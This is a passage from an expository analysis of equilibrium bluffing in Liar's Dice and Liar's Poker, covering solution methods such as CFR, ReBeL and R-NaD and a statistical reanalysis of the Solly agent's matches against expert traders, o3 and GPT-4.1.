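Burcsi and Nagy solved the same game for a die with any number of faces. With six faces, the second player wins 5/9 of rounds. In the strategy they give for the opener, a player who rolls 2 to 6 bids one of that face, and a player who rolls a 1 bids one of a face chosen at random from the other five. The opener therefore bluffs in a sixth of all rounds, always after rolling a 1, which is the least useful roll because "one 1" is the lowest bid.

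Making one face wild can change how often an optimal player bluffs. With three ordinary faces, the second player wins 5/9 of rounds, and an optimal strategy for the opener is to bluff whenever the die shows a 1. If the 3 is wild, the opener can instead win 5/9 of rounds by always bidding two of the face rolled. Counting a bluff as a bid of a face the opener doesn't hold, the bluffing rate drops from a third to zero.

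### How regret produces a bluff

Larger games have too many situations to solve by hand. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) finds approximate solutions by applying the regret method described in the first section to every decision in a game. It groups decisions by everything the player knows at that point, such as their card and the moves so far. Each group is called an information set, and Kuhn poker has 12.

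Every action starts with the same probability. For each information set, the algorithm calculates the average payoff of each action, assuming that both players otherwise follow their current policies. It subtracts the average payoff of the current mixture to get each action's regret, then updates the running totals and probabilities as before.

The first few passes through Kuhn poker show how a bluff emerges. In this example, the first player holds the 1, and both players update their policies after each pass.

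1. Everyone passes or bets with equal probability. Betting with the 1 loses 0.5 units on average, because the opponent gives up half the time, even with the 3. Passing loses 1.25 units, partly because the first player sometimes goes on to call a bet with the worst card. The current mixture loses 0.875 units, so the regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing. Only betting has a positive total, so its probability rises from 50% to 100%.
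2. The second player's policy has changed as well, and now calls every bet with a 2 or a 3. A bluff therefore loses two units, while passing loses one. This adds a full unit of regret for passing and none for betting. The totals are now 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, so the first player will bluff with 37.5% of 1s in the next pass.

The rate keeps swinging as the two policies respond to each other, and Neller and Lanctot stress that the last policy may not approach an equilibrium. The policy averaged over all the passes converges to one of Kuhn's solutions, with a bluffing rate between 0 and 1/3.

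The calculation uses only payoffs and probabilities, with no separate term for deception, but it does include an inference about the hidden card. CFR weights each card the opponent might hold by how likely the opponent was to play this way with it. If the second player has a 2 and faces a bet, and the first player bets the 3 three times as often as the 1, the 3 receives three times the weight. Calling then loses an average of one unit, the same as passing. A careful human would make the same inference, but CFR bases it on the known policy of a training partner instead of observations of a real opponent, and keeps only a table of probabilities after training.

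### Solving Dudo and Liar's Dice

Researchers studied Liar's Dice mathematically before they could solve it in full. In *The Tactics of Liar Dice*, Freeman (1989) analysed a version in which players can rethrow dice, and counted the ways to improve a hand after an honest claim. The best number of dice to rethrow was sometimes counterintuitive. This analysis covers only the game's probabilities, but working out when to lie also requires solving for the opponent's replies.

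Neller and Hnath were the first to compute an approximately optimal strategy for the full two-player game of Dudo. The game has more than 290 quintillion information sets, because a player may remember every bid made so far. They reduced these to fewer than 22 million by having players forget some earlier bids.

Even this was too much for standard CFR, which follows every possible sequence of bids and so visits the same information sets repeatedly. Dewey and colleagues cite a case from that work in which one pass for a single pair of rolls, with two dice against five, took about four and a half days. Neller and Hnath solved the problem by holding the strategies fixed throughout each pass, so the program could process each information set in order without retracing every path. Because the simplified player forgets some of the bids, an opponent who remembers them all might still be able to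 exploit it.

ReBeL, a later system from Facebook, plays Liar's Dice by looking ahead from the current bid, much as a chess program does from the current position. This is harder in games with hidden information. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the value of an action may depend on how likely the player is to choose it. A bluff that works because it is rare stops working when it becomes routine, so a program can't give it a fixed value and then decide how often to use it.

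ReBeL gets around this by including the players' beliefs in its description of the position. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which nobody can see their own card. Each player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action using the probabilities for the card that player holds. Everyone can then calculate the chance that each player holds each card. ReBeL makes this calculation from the public moves, solves the next few moves by CFR or a similar method, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions that follow.

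With one six-sided die per player, the CFR version of ReBeL had an exploitability of at most 0.024, where zero is optimal. Running CFR on the whole game reached 0.002, but this quickly becomes impractical as the game grows. ReBeL therefore comes close to optimal play in small versions of Liar's Dice. It also explicitly tracks what each player may hold, but it bases these estimates on policies it computes itself because it has no access to the real opponent's policy. The estimates could be badly wrong against an opponent with unusual habits, although the equilibrium guarantee would still keep ReBeL from losing much.

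### Regularized Nash dynamics

Dewey and colleagues trained Solly with regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) because the game was too large for CFR. R-NaD uses a neural network that learns from sampled rounds, so it doesn't need a table of every situation.

In simple self-play, policies can cycle, with one bluffing more until the other learns to challenge, then bluffing less until the other learns to believe it again. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that a common family of learning rules can cycle like this in two-player zero-sum games, repeatedly returning close to where it started. CFR deals with this by averaging its policies, but a neural network normally stores only the latest one.

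The remedy that Perolat and colleagues developed is to change the reward. Training starts with a reference policy, and the agent receives the units it wins minus a penalty for departing from that reference. The penalty damps the swings, so the policy settles. The settled policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. At a single decision, the probability of action a settles at

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × e^(Q(a)/η)

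Here π_ref is the reference policy, Q(a) is the average payoff of action a, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy bluffs 20% of the time, bluffing has an average payoff half a unit higher than the only alternative, and η is 1. The new policy would then bluff 29% of the time. If bluffing still had the higher payoff in the next round of training, the policy would bluff even more, but by then the opponent's policy would probably be challenging more often.

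If the new policy comes to equal the reference, the penalty disappears, and every action the agent still uses must have the same payoff. This is the indifference principle again. R-NaD therefore arrives at roughly the bluffing rates a game theorist would derive, even though nobody programmed in the principle or the idea of a bluff.

Payoffs can also be misleading for a while during training. Dewey and colleagues note that self-play often rewards unreasonably high bids because a weak opponent bids even higher and loses. This happens when the opponent is a copy that has not yet learned to challenge. More training should correct the problem, but it gets worse in larger games, where rounds are longer and it is harder to tell which bid led to the result.

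### Why equilibrium is not safe with three players

Equilibrium play is guaranteed to protect a player against a single opponent, but this guarantee fails with three players because a change in Ben's play may cost Ana money that goes to Cal.

A simple game shows how bad this can be. Ana, Ben and Cal each secretly choose 1 or 2. A player who chooses differently from the other two collects one unit from each. If all three match, nobody pays. The payoffs are the same as for a successful final bid in three-player Liar's Poker. If all three choose at random with equal probability, they break even on average and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

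Now suppose Ben always chooses 1 and Cal always chooses 2. Whatever Ana chooses, she matches one of them and the other collects, so she loses one unit every round. Ben and Cal don't need to have agreed on this or even know about each other's habits. If Ana continues to choose at random, they each gain half a unit a round on average, and neither would do better by changing, so this is also an equilibrium.

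Players also can't safely combine strategies from different equilibria. This game has an equilibrium in which Ana always chooses 1, another in which Ben does, and a third in which Cal does. If each player follows the equilibrium in which they choose 1, all three match, and any one of them could win two units by switching to 2. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. That is why both of Ana's optimal openings in the two-digit game worked against the same strategy from Ben.

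Finding an equilibrium is also harder with three or more players. Neither CFR nor R-NaD is guaranteed to reach one, so researchers have to test how well each method does. In *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Ganzfried (2020) compared CFR on multiplayer games with fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the others' past play. Fictitious play came closer to equilibrium across a variety of games. Brown and colleagues had found the opposite in two-player Liar's Dice with a six-sided die, where CFR reached an exploitability of 0.002, compared with 0.039 for fictitious play. The best method for two players may therefore not be the best for three.

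Dewey and colleagues saw a problem like Ben and Cal's habits when they put Solly at a table with two copies of o3, a language model from OpenAI. In this preliminary test, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Both copies treated bids as honest and bid predictably from their own hands, so one could use what the other revealed. The researchers describe this as a subtle form of collusion, although it probably happened by accident because the two players had the same habits. Solly had beaten o3 in two-player games, which shows that a good result against one opponent does not guarantee a good result against two.

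Three-player Liar's Poker therefore has no single correct bluffing rate to compare with Solly's, and even an exact equilibrium strategy might not have won money. Dewey and colleagues instead chose matches against expert humans as their main test.

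## Comparing a self-trained agent with expert human players

Solly played 100 hands against expert humans in each of three formats. Its results were roughly even with theirs, but 100 hands per format are too few to tell whether it is better or worse. It did play differently from the experts, especially in how often it rebid.

### How Solly learned

Dewey and colleagues deliberately kept Solly small to see how far they could get with limited computing power. It is a simple neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The inputs are the player's hand and seat, all the bids and challenges so far in the round, and whether a rebid is in play. In the three-player 3x3 game, the network has 28 outputs for choosing a move, one for each of the 27 bids and one for a challenge. It also estimates how well the player will do in the round.

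Solly picks its move at random according to the network's probabilities and does not look ahead. Pluribus, an agent that beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, searched through possible continuations as it played. Dewey and colleagues think Solly would very likely have played better with some form of search. They trained Solly on Mac computers with 8 to 24 GB of memory, while training Pluribus took 12,400 core hours on a 64-core server.

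Every copy of Solly in a training game used the same network, so each round gave it experience from every seat. The program stopped any round that reached a move limit, which was 15 moves in the three-player game, and did not learn from the rounds it stopped. When the researchers set the limit too low for the size of the game, the agents opened well but played worse as the round approached it.

Solly trained on between 500 million and 2.5 billion hands in total. The human players estimated that they had played 40,000 to 50,000 hands in their lives, based on about 40 hands a day, three days a week, for seven to nine years. Solly had at least 10,000 times as much practice. It also practiced the formats used in the matches, whereas the traders presumably learned mostly on eight-digit serial numbers. A 3x3 match therefore tests both their skill at Liar's Poker and how well that skill transfers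 to a smaller game.

### The human players

Dewey and colleagues recruited seven players, most of them Wall Street veterans of the 1980s and 1990s. Jeffrey Rosenbluth ran fixed-income arbitrage at Salomon Brothers. Victor Haghani and Eric Rosenfeld also worked there before co-founding the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Aaron Brown led a group that applied systematic Liar's Poker strategies on trading floors, and Peter Muller has won a Wall Street poker tournament three times.

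The player who did best against Solly had played only a few hundred hands of Liar's Poker, but had a lot of experience with Scrabble, chess and two-player poker. This player sometimes thought for more than a minute before moving, and Dewey and colleagues take this as a sign that extra thinking time helps. The player's success could also mean that general skill at games matters more in the 3x3 format than years of playing Liar's Poker, or the player may have been lucky. Each person played too few hands to distinguish between these explanations.

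Dewey and colleagues credit one of the players, Rosenbluth, with significant contributions to the early stages of the research and thank another, Haghani, for helpful discussions. The two men may have known more about Solly than a stranger would, but Solly could not have picked up their habits because it learned only by playing itself.

Some matches took place online and others in person. All 100 hands of the three-player match came from one three- to four-hour session in New York, with two humans against Solly in each hand.

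One player found Solly easier to face than a human because he could concentrate on the best bid without worrying that the speed of his bid would give away his hand. The humans could not read Solly's face either, so the matches did not test the skill that Lewis most admired in the great players.

### The results

| Format | Hands Solly won | Units won per 100 hands | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
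|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3, two players | 48% | −4 | 10 | −24 to +16 |
| 5x5, two players | 55% | +10 | 10 | −10 to +30 |
| 3x3, three players | 54% | +17 | 15 | −13 to +47 |

The standard error measures how much luck would typically change a result if the same players repeated the match. The confidence intervals are calculated from it, and all three include zero.

According to the abstract, Solly plays at an elite human level and wins over 50% of hands in both two-player and multiplayer games. In two-player games, it won over 50% of hands only in the 5x5 format. It lost slightly more often than it won in the 3x3 format, although the difference is well within the range of luck.

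With two players, every hand is worth one unit, so the win rate and the units are equivalent measures. With three players, the win rate is harder to interpret. A true final bid produces one winner and two losers, and a false one produces two winners and one loser, so three equal players would each win half their hands only if half of the final bids were true. Dewey and colleagues report a 46% win rate for the humans. If this is the average per human, the average for the whole table was just under 49%, and Solly was about five points above it.

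Units are a better measure here because the players' totals always add up to zero. Solly won 17 units from the two humans, so they lost an average of 8.5 units each over the 100 hands.

### How many hands it would take

Dewey and colleagues tested the three-player result against the hypothesis that Solly was no better or worse than the humans, with true average winnings of zero. Solly won an average of 0.17 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.15. If the hypothesis were true, luck alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 26% of the time (p ≈ 0.26), so they could not reject it.

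This result doesn't show that Solly and the humans are equally good. The confidence interval includes a loss of 13 units per 100 hands, which would make Solly clearly worse than its opponents, and a gain of 47, which would make it far better. A shorter match would have had a wider interval and been even less likely to reject equality, but it would have been weaker evidence that the players were equal.

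To show that the agent and the expert players are about equal, the researchers would first have to decide how small a difference must be to count as equal. Suppose they chose 10 units per 100 hands in either direction. If there were truly no difference, they would need about 1,900 hands for an 80% chance of showing that any difference was within those limits, using the usual 5% error rate.

Confirming that Solly is better would take fewer hands if its edge is as large as it appeared. The number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is approximately

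n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true edge per hand and σ is the standard deviation of the result of a single hand. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The standard error is σ divided by the square root of the number of hands. It was 0.15 over 100 hands, so σ is 1.5. With an edge of 0.17, n is about 610.

The actual match had only about a 20% chance of producing a statistically significant result, even if Solly's true edge was 0.17. Playing 610 hands would take 18 to 24 hours at the pace of the New York session. If the true edge were half as large, the match would need four times as many hands.

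In *What I learned playing liar's poker against AI*, a newspaper column about the matches, Aaron Brown (2026) writes that the results do not show Solly to be significantly worse than elite humans, and that showing it to be better would take more data. He also thinks Solly is close enough to the best humans that it should dominate amateurs. That is plausible but untested, and the best result against Solly came from a player who was nearly a beginner at Liar's Poker.

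More hands against the same two people would only show more precisely how well Solly does against those two, whose particular habits may make them easier or harder for it to beat. The researchers would learn more from 600 hands if they divided them among a dozen players.

### Taking luck out of the score

Poker researchers also struggle to get statistically significant results, even from long matches. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Professionals consider this a huge margin, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

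AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) adjusts the score of each hand for luck, so that each hand provides more information. It needs the policy of at least one player, which researchers usually have when that player is a program. The adjustments come from three sources, illustrated below with invented numbers for Solly.

1. **The opponents' cards.** Suppose Solly does 0.6 units worse than average when a given opponent has three of a kind, 0.3 units better when that opponent has one of each digit, and exactly average when the opponent has two of a kind. AIVAT would add 0.6 to Solly's score after the first kind of deal and subtract 0.3 after the second. Three of a kind is half as likely as one of each digit, so the adjustments cancel out over many hands.
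2. **Solly's random choices.** Suppose Solly bids "three 3s" 70% of the time, which is worth 0.2 units on average, and "three 2s" 30% of the time, which costs 0.1. Its policy is then worth 0.11 units at this point. If it happens to choose "three 2s", AIVAT adds 0.21 to the score, because the random choice turned out worse than average. If it chooses "three 3s", AIVAT subtracts 0.09.
3. **Solly's own cards.** The humans can't see Solly's hand, so they would have made the same moves if it had held different digits and bid the same way. Suppose Solly's final bid is "four 3s" and the humans hold two 3s between them. Solly has only one, so it loses two units. But if its policy implies that it would hold at least two 3s in 70% of the cases where it bids like this, the bid wins two units 70% of the time and loses two 30% of the time. AIVAT replaces the loss of two units with an average gain of 0.8.

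The full method also averages the adjustments for Solly's choices over the hands it might have held. Each adjustment has the same basic form:

adjustment = E[u(a)] − u(o)

Here u is the estimated value of a card or move, o is the card or move that occurred, and the expectation E is the average over all those that could have occurred, weighted by probability.

The estimates don't have to be accurate, because the adjustments average zero for any values u gives, as long as the probabilities are right. Bad estimates remove less of the luck, but they don't favor either side. Burch and colleagues prove that the adjusted score is unbiased, so an agent can't improve its expected score by changing its play to suit the method.

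In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, a system for testing poker programs, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a match can be about ten times shorter for the same precision.

*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus lost chips overall in its match against five humans at a time, but that its AIVAT score showed it was better than they were.

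AIVAT can change a player's measured loss into a win, so researchers should choose its estimates before the match. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that nobody has fitted the estimates to the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this assumption using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match, adjusting the estimates to make the scores as consistent as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds a hand, about 20 times what poker players consider an immense win rate. This is impossible, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Kim and Sandholm could also make the same player appear to be a significant winner or a significant loser by choosing different estimates.

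This method would suit Solly well because Dewey and colleagues have its exact policy, and its network already estimates how well a player will do. They could use the estimates from before the match. They reported only the raw scores, but they recorded the three-player session, so they could still calculate an adjusted score if the records include every hand and bid.

AIVAT would probably help less in Liar's Poker than in two-player poker, where it makes 100 hands roughly as informative as 1,000 raw ones. Kim and Sandholm note that the method removes more luck when researchers know more of the players' policies, and at this table they know only one of three. Much of the luck in poker also comes from a few very large pots, whereas no player can win or lose more than two units on a hand of three-player Liar's Poker. The adjusted estimate would probably differ from 0.17, so it might show that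 Solly had been lucky.

### Solly's rebids

The difference in rebidding is much clearer than the difference in winnings. In the three-player match, the gap between Solly's rebid rate (33%) and each human's (8%) has a standard error of about five percentage points. If Solly and the humans rebid equally often, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 such matches.

A match can establish an agent's style of play in far fewer hands than it takes to show whether that style is effective. The same 100 hands were enough to establish the difference in rebidding but not a difference in skill. The typical swing in one hand is almost nine times as large as Solly's apparent edge. The gap in rebidding is large compared with its variation, and about 40 hands would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

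This calculation treats the hands as independent, but they are not quite, because they all come from one session with the same people. Solly's rate is easy to confirm with more simulated games. The humans' rate could differ with other players or on another day, so it would be premature to conclude that experts in general rebid in 8% of hands.

Dewey and colleagues write that Solly's frequent rebids go against what human players have long considered optimal. Experts value the rebid most with a strong hand, whereas Solly evidently uses it more widely. This could make sense, because a misleading bid does little harm if the player can replace it, or it could mean that Solly often has to escape from bad bids.

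### Forcing bids

Solly also opened differently from the human players. It often did not make a forcing bid, an opening high enough that the next player needs a good hand to raise it safely. The human players considered opening without one a mistake.

Dewey and colleagues illustrate the convention with the two-player 8x10 game. If the first player opens with "one 1", the second can reply "one 2", a safe bid that reveals almost nothing. If the first player instead opens with "two 0s", any raise has to claim at least three of a digit, because zero is the highest digit in this game. A bid of three has a 57% chance of being right if the bidder holds two of that digit, and a 19% chance if they hold one.

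Almost every eight-digit hand contains at least one pair, so the second player can usually make an honest raise. But that raise reveals to the opener which digit the second player is strong in. The second player can hide this only by challenging or taking a larger risk.

The convention also works in the two-digit game from the previous section. There, "one 2" is a forcing bid because any raise has to claim two of a digit. Always opening with "one 2" was one of the optimal strategies.

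In the three-player 3x3 game, forcing bids are either weak or risky. An opening of "three 3s" forces the next player to claim four of something. That claim has a 65% chance of being true if the player has two of a kind and a 32% chance if they have one of each digit. But 78% of hands contain at least two of a kind, so the next player usually has a reasonable raise. An opening of "four 3s" is much harder to raise, because only a player with three of a kind has a better than even chance of being right with five, but the opener needs at least two 3s for it to be a good bid. Experts who brought their habits from the eight-digit game may therefore have overestimated how much forcing bids would help.

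Dewey and colleagues similarly suggest that humans give the opening bid more weight than it deserves. They compare Solly's unconventional play to move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts. They also say that Solly's bids sometimes confused the human players into losing with better hands. But they acknowledge that proving that its bidding is an improvement would take more research and more games. AlphaGo won its match against Lee Sedol, whereas Solly's results don't show whether its openings are better than the humans', worse or equally good.

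Perhaps neither side was making a mistake, because forcing and quiet openings could be equally profitable with some hands. Researchers could test this by having Solly play the same hands with each type of opening over millions of simulated rounds. That would measure the value of the openings against other copies of Solly, but human opponents might respond differently.

### Was Solly aggressive or passive?

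According to Dewey and colleagues, the human players found Solly's style aggressive and thought the agent would have won more under the full Salomon rules, which include extra bonuses. The players also suspected that their own play was less random than Solly's and perhaps weaker as a result.

Brown, one of those players, describes almost the opposite. In his view, good human players try to force hard decisions on their opponents, while Solly was "more passive" and often made nearly meaningless bids to pass the time. He says it tended to nudge humans up to bids it could challenge, which made it vulnerable to being challenged itself.

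These accounts may describe different parts of the round. A player who opens with a low bid looks passive, and one who responds to a challenge by rebidding looks aggressive. Solly did both more often than the humans. Brown may also have played in different matches from the people who called Solly aggressive. The researchers could check either description by publishing the full sequence of bids and measuring how far each player raised the bidding on each turn.

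Another of Brown's observations is easier to check. He writes that Solly was unbeatable with a strong hand but struggled with moderate or weak ones, and that the elite humans were more balanced. Dewey and colleagues report win rates by type of hand in the 3x3 games:

| Hand | Share of deals | Solly, two players | Humans, two players | Solly, three players | Humans, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
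| One of each digit | 22% | 34% | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| Two of a kind | 67% | 47% | 49% | 48% | 36% |
| Three of a kind | 11% | 100% | 92% | 71% | 78% |

Brown's description fits the two-player results, in which Solly won every time it had three of a kind and did slightly worse than the humans with other hands. In the three-player match, Solly did worse than the humans with its strongest hands and better with moderate and weak ones. Brown's column discusses the multiplayer match, so his description doesn't fit the results it seems to be about. He also reports 120 matches, while the paper reports 100 hands.

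Neither pattern is strong evidence, because some of these groups contain very few hands. A player can expect three of a kind only about 11 times in 100 hands, so the result of one hand changes that win rate by about nine percentage points. Solly's perfect two-player record with three of a kind therefore probably covers about a dozen hands.

The most useful comparison is for two of a kind, which Dewey and colleagues say has a disproportionate effect on the overall result because it is the most common hand. In the three-player match, Solly won 48% of the time with it and the humans won 36%. The gap is about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but could easily be luck. If the gap is real, Solly's advantage came mainly from playing ordinary hands well, though Brown thought Solly was weak there.

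Brown's impression of Solly can still be valuable because he has played the game for decades and may have noticed bidding patterns that do not appear in the win rates. But he saw only some of Solly's hands and probably remembers the dramatic ones best. His account is a good source of hypotheses to test in a longer match, such as whether challenging Solly earlier would make it lose more.

Brown hopes that Solly benefited from his unfamiliarity with its strategy and that he might learn to exploit it with more practice, though he says he can't be sure. Dewey and colleagues state in their abstract that Solly was "not easily exploitable by world-class human players." The matches provide little support for this, because the experts had only a few hours to look for weaknesses and the range of plausible results includes Solly losing to them. Programs that the researchers trained specifically to beat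 Solly had much more practice and did find ways to win.

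## Reading the balance between bids and challenges

Dewey and colleagues report how each player's wins in the 3x3 game split between true final bids and successful challenges. The table below gives the results of the two-player games. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model that, unlike o3, does not reason at length before answering. The exploiter is a program that the researchers trained to beat Solly.

| Opponent | Rounds Solly won | Share of Solly's wins by bid | Share of opponent's wins by bid |
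|---|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | 48% | 42% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 83% | 34% |
| o3 | 55% | 70% | 53% |
| Exploiter | 45% | 35% | 53% |

The share of wins by bid is an unreliable measure of how well or how boldly a player bids. It leaves out the player's failed bids, which count as the opponent's wins by challenge, and it depends heavily on how often the player makes the final bid. Dewey and colleagues rely on it when they cite o3's 53% share as evidence that o3 performed better in bidding than GPT-4.1.

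Suppose two equally good players play 100 rounds, and half of each player's final bids are true. The first player makes 76 of the final bids and the second makes 24. The first wins 38 rounds by bid and 12 by challenge, and the second wins 12 by bid and 38 by challenge. Each wins 50 rounds, but 76% of the first player's wins are by bid and only 24% of the second's are.

### Who made the final bid

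In a two-player game, Solly made the final bid whenever it won by bid or its opponent won by challenge, so adding those wins gives the number of final bids Solly made. Dewey and colleagues do not report this number, and the counts below are reconstructed from their rounded percentages.

Against the humans, Solly won 48 of 100 rounds, 20 of them (42%) by bid. The humans won the other 52, 20 of them (38%) by challenge. Solly therefore made 40 final bids, of which 20 were true. The humans made the other 60, of which 32 were true.

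| Opponent | Rounds | Solly's final bids | Share true | Opponent's final bids | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | 100 | 40 | 50% | 60 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 762 | 65% | 238 | 57% |
| o3 | 1,000 | 596 | 65% | 404 | 59% |
| Exploiter | Per 1,000 | 416 | 38% | 584 | 50% |

Only one set of whole numbers fits the figures for the match against the humans. In the other rows, rounding could change the number of final bids by about six and the share of those bids that were true by about one percentage point.

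In these counts, o3 clearly made the final bid more often than GPT-4.1, in 40% of rounds compared with 24%. The counts do not support the claim that o3 also bid better. About 59% of its final bids were true, compared with 57% of GPT-4.1's, and luck could easily explain a gap that small. GPT-4.1's final bids were also true at least as often as the expert humans', even though its share of wins by bid was little more than half of theirs.

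GPT-4.1 did badly in the 762 rounds that ended with its challenge, because Solly's bid was true in about two thirds of them. However, challenging a bid that is probably true may still be the best move if every legal raise is even less likely to be true.

### Why the balance depends on the opponent

Solly could not adapt during play, yet it made the final bid in 40% of rounds against humans and 76% against GPT-4.1. The gap is about seven standard errors, too large to plausibly be luck. Its final bids were also true more often against GPT-4.1 (65%, up from 50%), but this change is less certain because Solly made only 40 final bids against the humans. The balance between bids and challenges therefore depends on both players, and it makes no sense to call Solly a bidder or a challenger without naming the opponent.

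An opponent affects the balance between bids and challenges most directly by choosing when to stop raising. An opponent who challenges early leaves Solly with a low final bid, which is more likely to be true, while one who keeps raising takes the final bid away from Solly.

The Salomon rules can amplify this effect, because the final bidder opens the next round. Suppose Solly makes the final bid in 80% of the rounds it opens and 60% of the rounds its opponent opens. If they took turns opening, Solly would make 70% of the final bids. Under the Salomon rules, it would open more often and make 75% of them.

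The opponent also determines which of Solly's bids become final. Suppose Solly holds one 3 in the two-player game and bids "two 3s". There is a 70% chance that at least one of the opponent's three digits is a 3. But if the opponent raises with two or more 3s, challenges with fewer, and Solly always asks for a count, only 60% of the bids that reach a count will be true. Brown's column about the matches, reprinted as ThePrint's *Poker face*, compares the final bidder to a trader who bids higher than anyone else and profits only if everyone's combined information justifies the price. The final bidder tends to be the player who was most optimistic about the digit, and the other players' refusal to raise is evidence against the bid.

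Rebids make the final bids harder to compare. GPT-4.1 never rebid, so it made all 238 of its final bids before anyone challenged them. Some of Solly's 762 final bids probably replaced bids that GPT-4.1 had already challenged. A high success rate for Solly's final bids may therefore be partly due to its ability to abandon its worst bids.

### The three-player match

In the three-player match, Dewey and colleagues report that half of Solly's wins were by bid, compared with 31% of the humans' wins. If three equal players each make a third of the final bids, and half of all final bids are true, a third of each player's wins will be by bid, because every final bid has two challengers. The humans were close to this neutral figure, and Solly was well above it even though its wins were split evenly between bids and challenges.

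The number of final bids is harder to recover with three players because a false bid produces two winners, but it can be worked out from Solly's winnings. Solly won 54 rounds, 27 by bid and 27 by challenge. A successful bid earns two units and a successful challenge earns one, so it collected 81 units. It finished only 17 units ahead, so it lost 64 units in the other 46 rounds.

If Solly had been a challenger in all 46 losses, it would have lost only 46 units. A failed bid loses one unit more than an unsuccessful challenge, so the other 18 units must come from 18 failed bids. Solly therefore made 45 final bids, and 27 of them, or 60%, were true.

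The humans' published results provide a check. The humans must have made the other 55 final bids, of which 28 were true and 27 false.

- They won 28 times by bid.
- Both of them won each time one of Solly's 18 bids failed, which makes 36 wins by challenge.
- One of them won each time the other's bid failed, which makes 27 more.

That is 91 wins in 200 chances, or 45.5%, and 31% of the wins were by bid. Dewey and colleagues report 46% and 31%. The same counts give their standard error of 0.15 units per round.

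Solly's wins were split evenly between final bids and challenges, but its entire profit came from its final bids. Those bids earned 54 units and lost 36, for a profit of 18. As a challenger, Solly won 27 units and lost 28. The humans made two units on their final bids and lost 19 as challengers, 18 of them against Solly.

This could still be luck. If each of Solly's 45 final bids had only an even chance of being true, 27 or more would be true about 12% of the time.

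Brown's impression, in ThePrint, was that Solly drew humans into bids it could challenge and was itself vulnerable to challenges. The reconstruction is consistent with this for the two-player match, in which the humans made most of the final bids and half of Solly's failed, but not for the three-player match. There, Solly made more final bids than the average human (45 compared with 27.5), gained nothing overall from challenging, and profited when the humans challenged it.

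### How the payoffs change the right balance

With three players, the final bidder plays for twice as much as each challenger, which changes when a player should raise. Let q be the chance that the current bid is true and p the chance that the player's best raise is true. Assume that the round ends with a count whichever move the player chooses. With three players, challenging earns an average of 1 − 2q units and raising earns 4p − 2, so raising is better when

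p > 3/4 − q/2

With two players, both moves are for one unit, and raising is better when p > 1 − q.

Suppose Ben holds 2, 3, 3 in the three-player game and faces a bid of "four 2s". Going by his own hand, that bid has a 32% chance of being true, and "four 3s" has a 65% chance. Challenging earns him 0.36 units on average and raising earns 0.60, so he should raise. If a bid won or lost only one unit, raising would earn 0.30 and he should challenge, even though the probabilities are the same.

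The higher stakes also make desperate raises worse. If the current bid has an 80% chance of being true, raising to a bid with a 30% chance is better than challenging in the two-player game, but not in the three-player game. Compared with the two-player payoffs, the three-player payoffs favor raising when the current bid is probably false and the player has a good raise, and challenging when the current bid is probably true and the raise is probably false.

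### Separating luck in the deal from judgement

A player may make more successful bids because it was dealt better hands. Dewey and colleagues report win rates by type of hand, which allow a rough correction for this. Weighting Solly's win rates by how often each type is dealt (22%, 67% and 11%, from weakest to strongest) estimates how often it would have won with a typical mix of hands.

| Solly's win rate with | Against humans | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3 | Against the exploiter |
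|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each digit | 34% | 36% | 10% | 29% |
| Two of a kind | 47% | 61% | 62% | 45% |
| Three of a kind | 100% | 91% | 90% | 70% |
| All hands, as dealt | 48% | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| All hands, average deal | 50% | 59% | 54% | 44% |

Solly seems to have had slightly poor hands in the two-player match against the humans. The same correction leaves the humans at 52%, so about half of their four-point lead may have come from the deal. In the three-player match, the correction leaves Solly at 54% and lowers the humans from 46% to 44%, so better hands don't seem to explain Solly's profit.

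The correction is crude because it treats three 1s and three 3s as equally good, although 3s are easier to raise with, and it ignores the opponents' hands. It also doesn't remove the luck in Solly's own random choices. Burch and colleagues describe the same limitation in an older method, MIVAT, which adjusts for the cards dealt but not for a lucky choice between two moves. They designed AIVAT partly to fix this.

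Solly's results with each type of hand also depended on the opponent. With one of each digit, it won 36% of rounds against GPT-4.1 but only 10% against o3, even though its policy was the same. Each match probably included more than 200 such hands, so the gap is far too large to be luck. It accounts for almost all of the drop in Solly's overall win rate from 60% to 55%. Perhaps o3 was better at challenging Solly's bluffs with weak hands or raised them successfully. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, because they do not separate the wins with each type of hand into bids and challenges.

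### What to record

An evaluator could answer such questions by recording every decision and the result of each round. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) did this for three fairly small language models playing five games, including Liar's Dice with one die per player. For each decision, they logged the information given to the model, its legal moves, the move it made, the probability a near-equilibrium policy would have given each move, and the reward.

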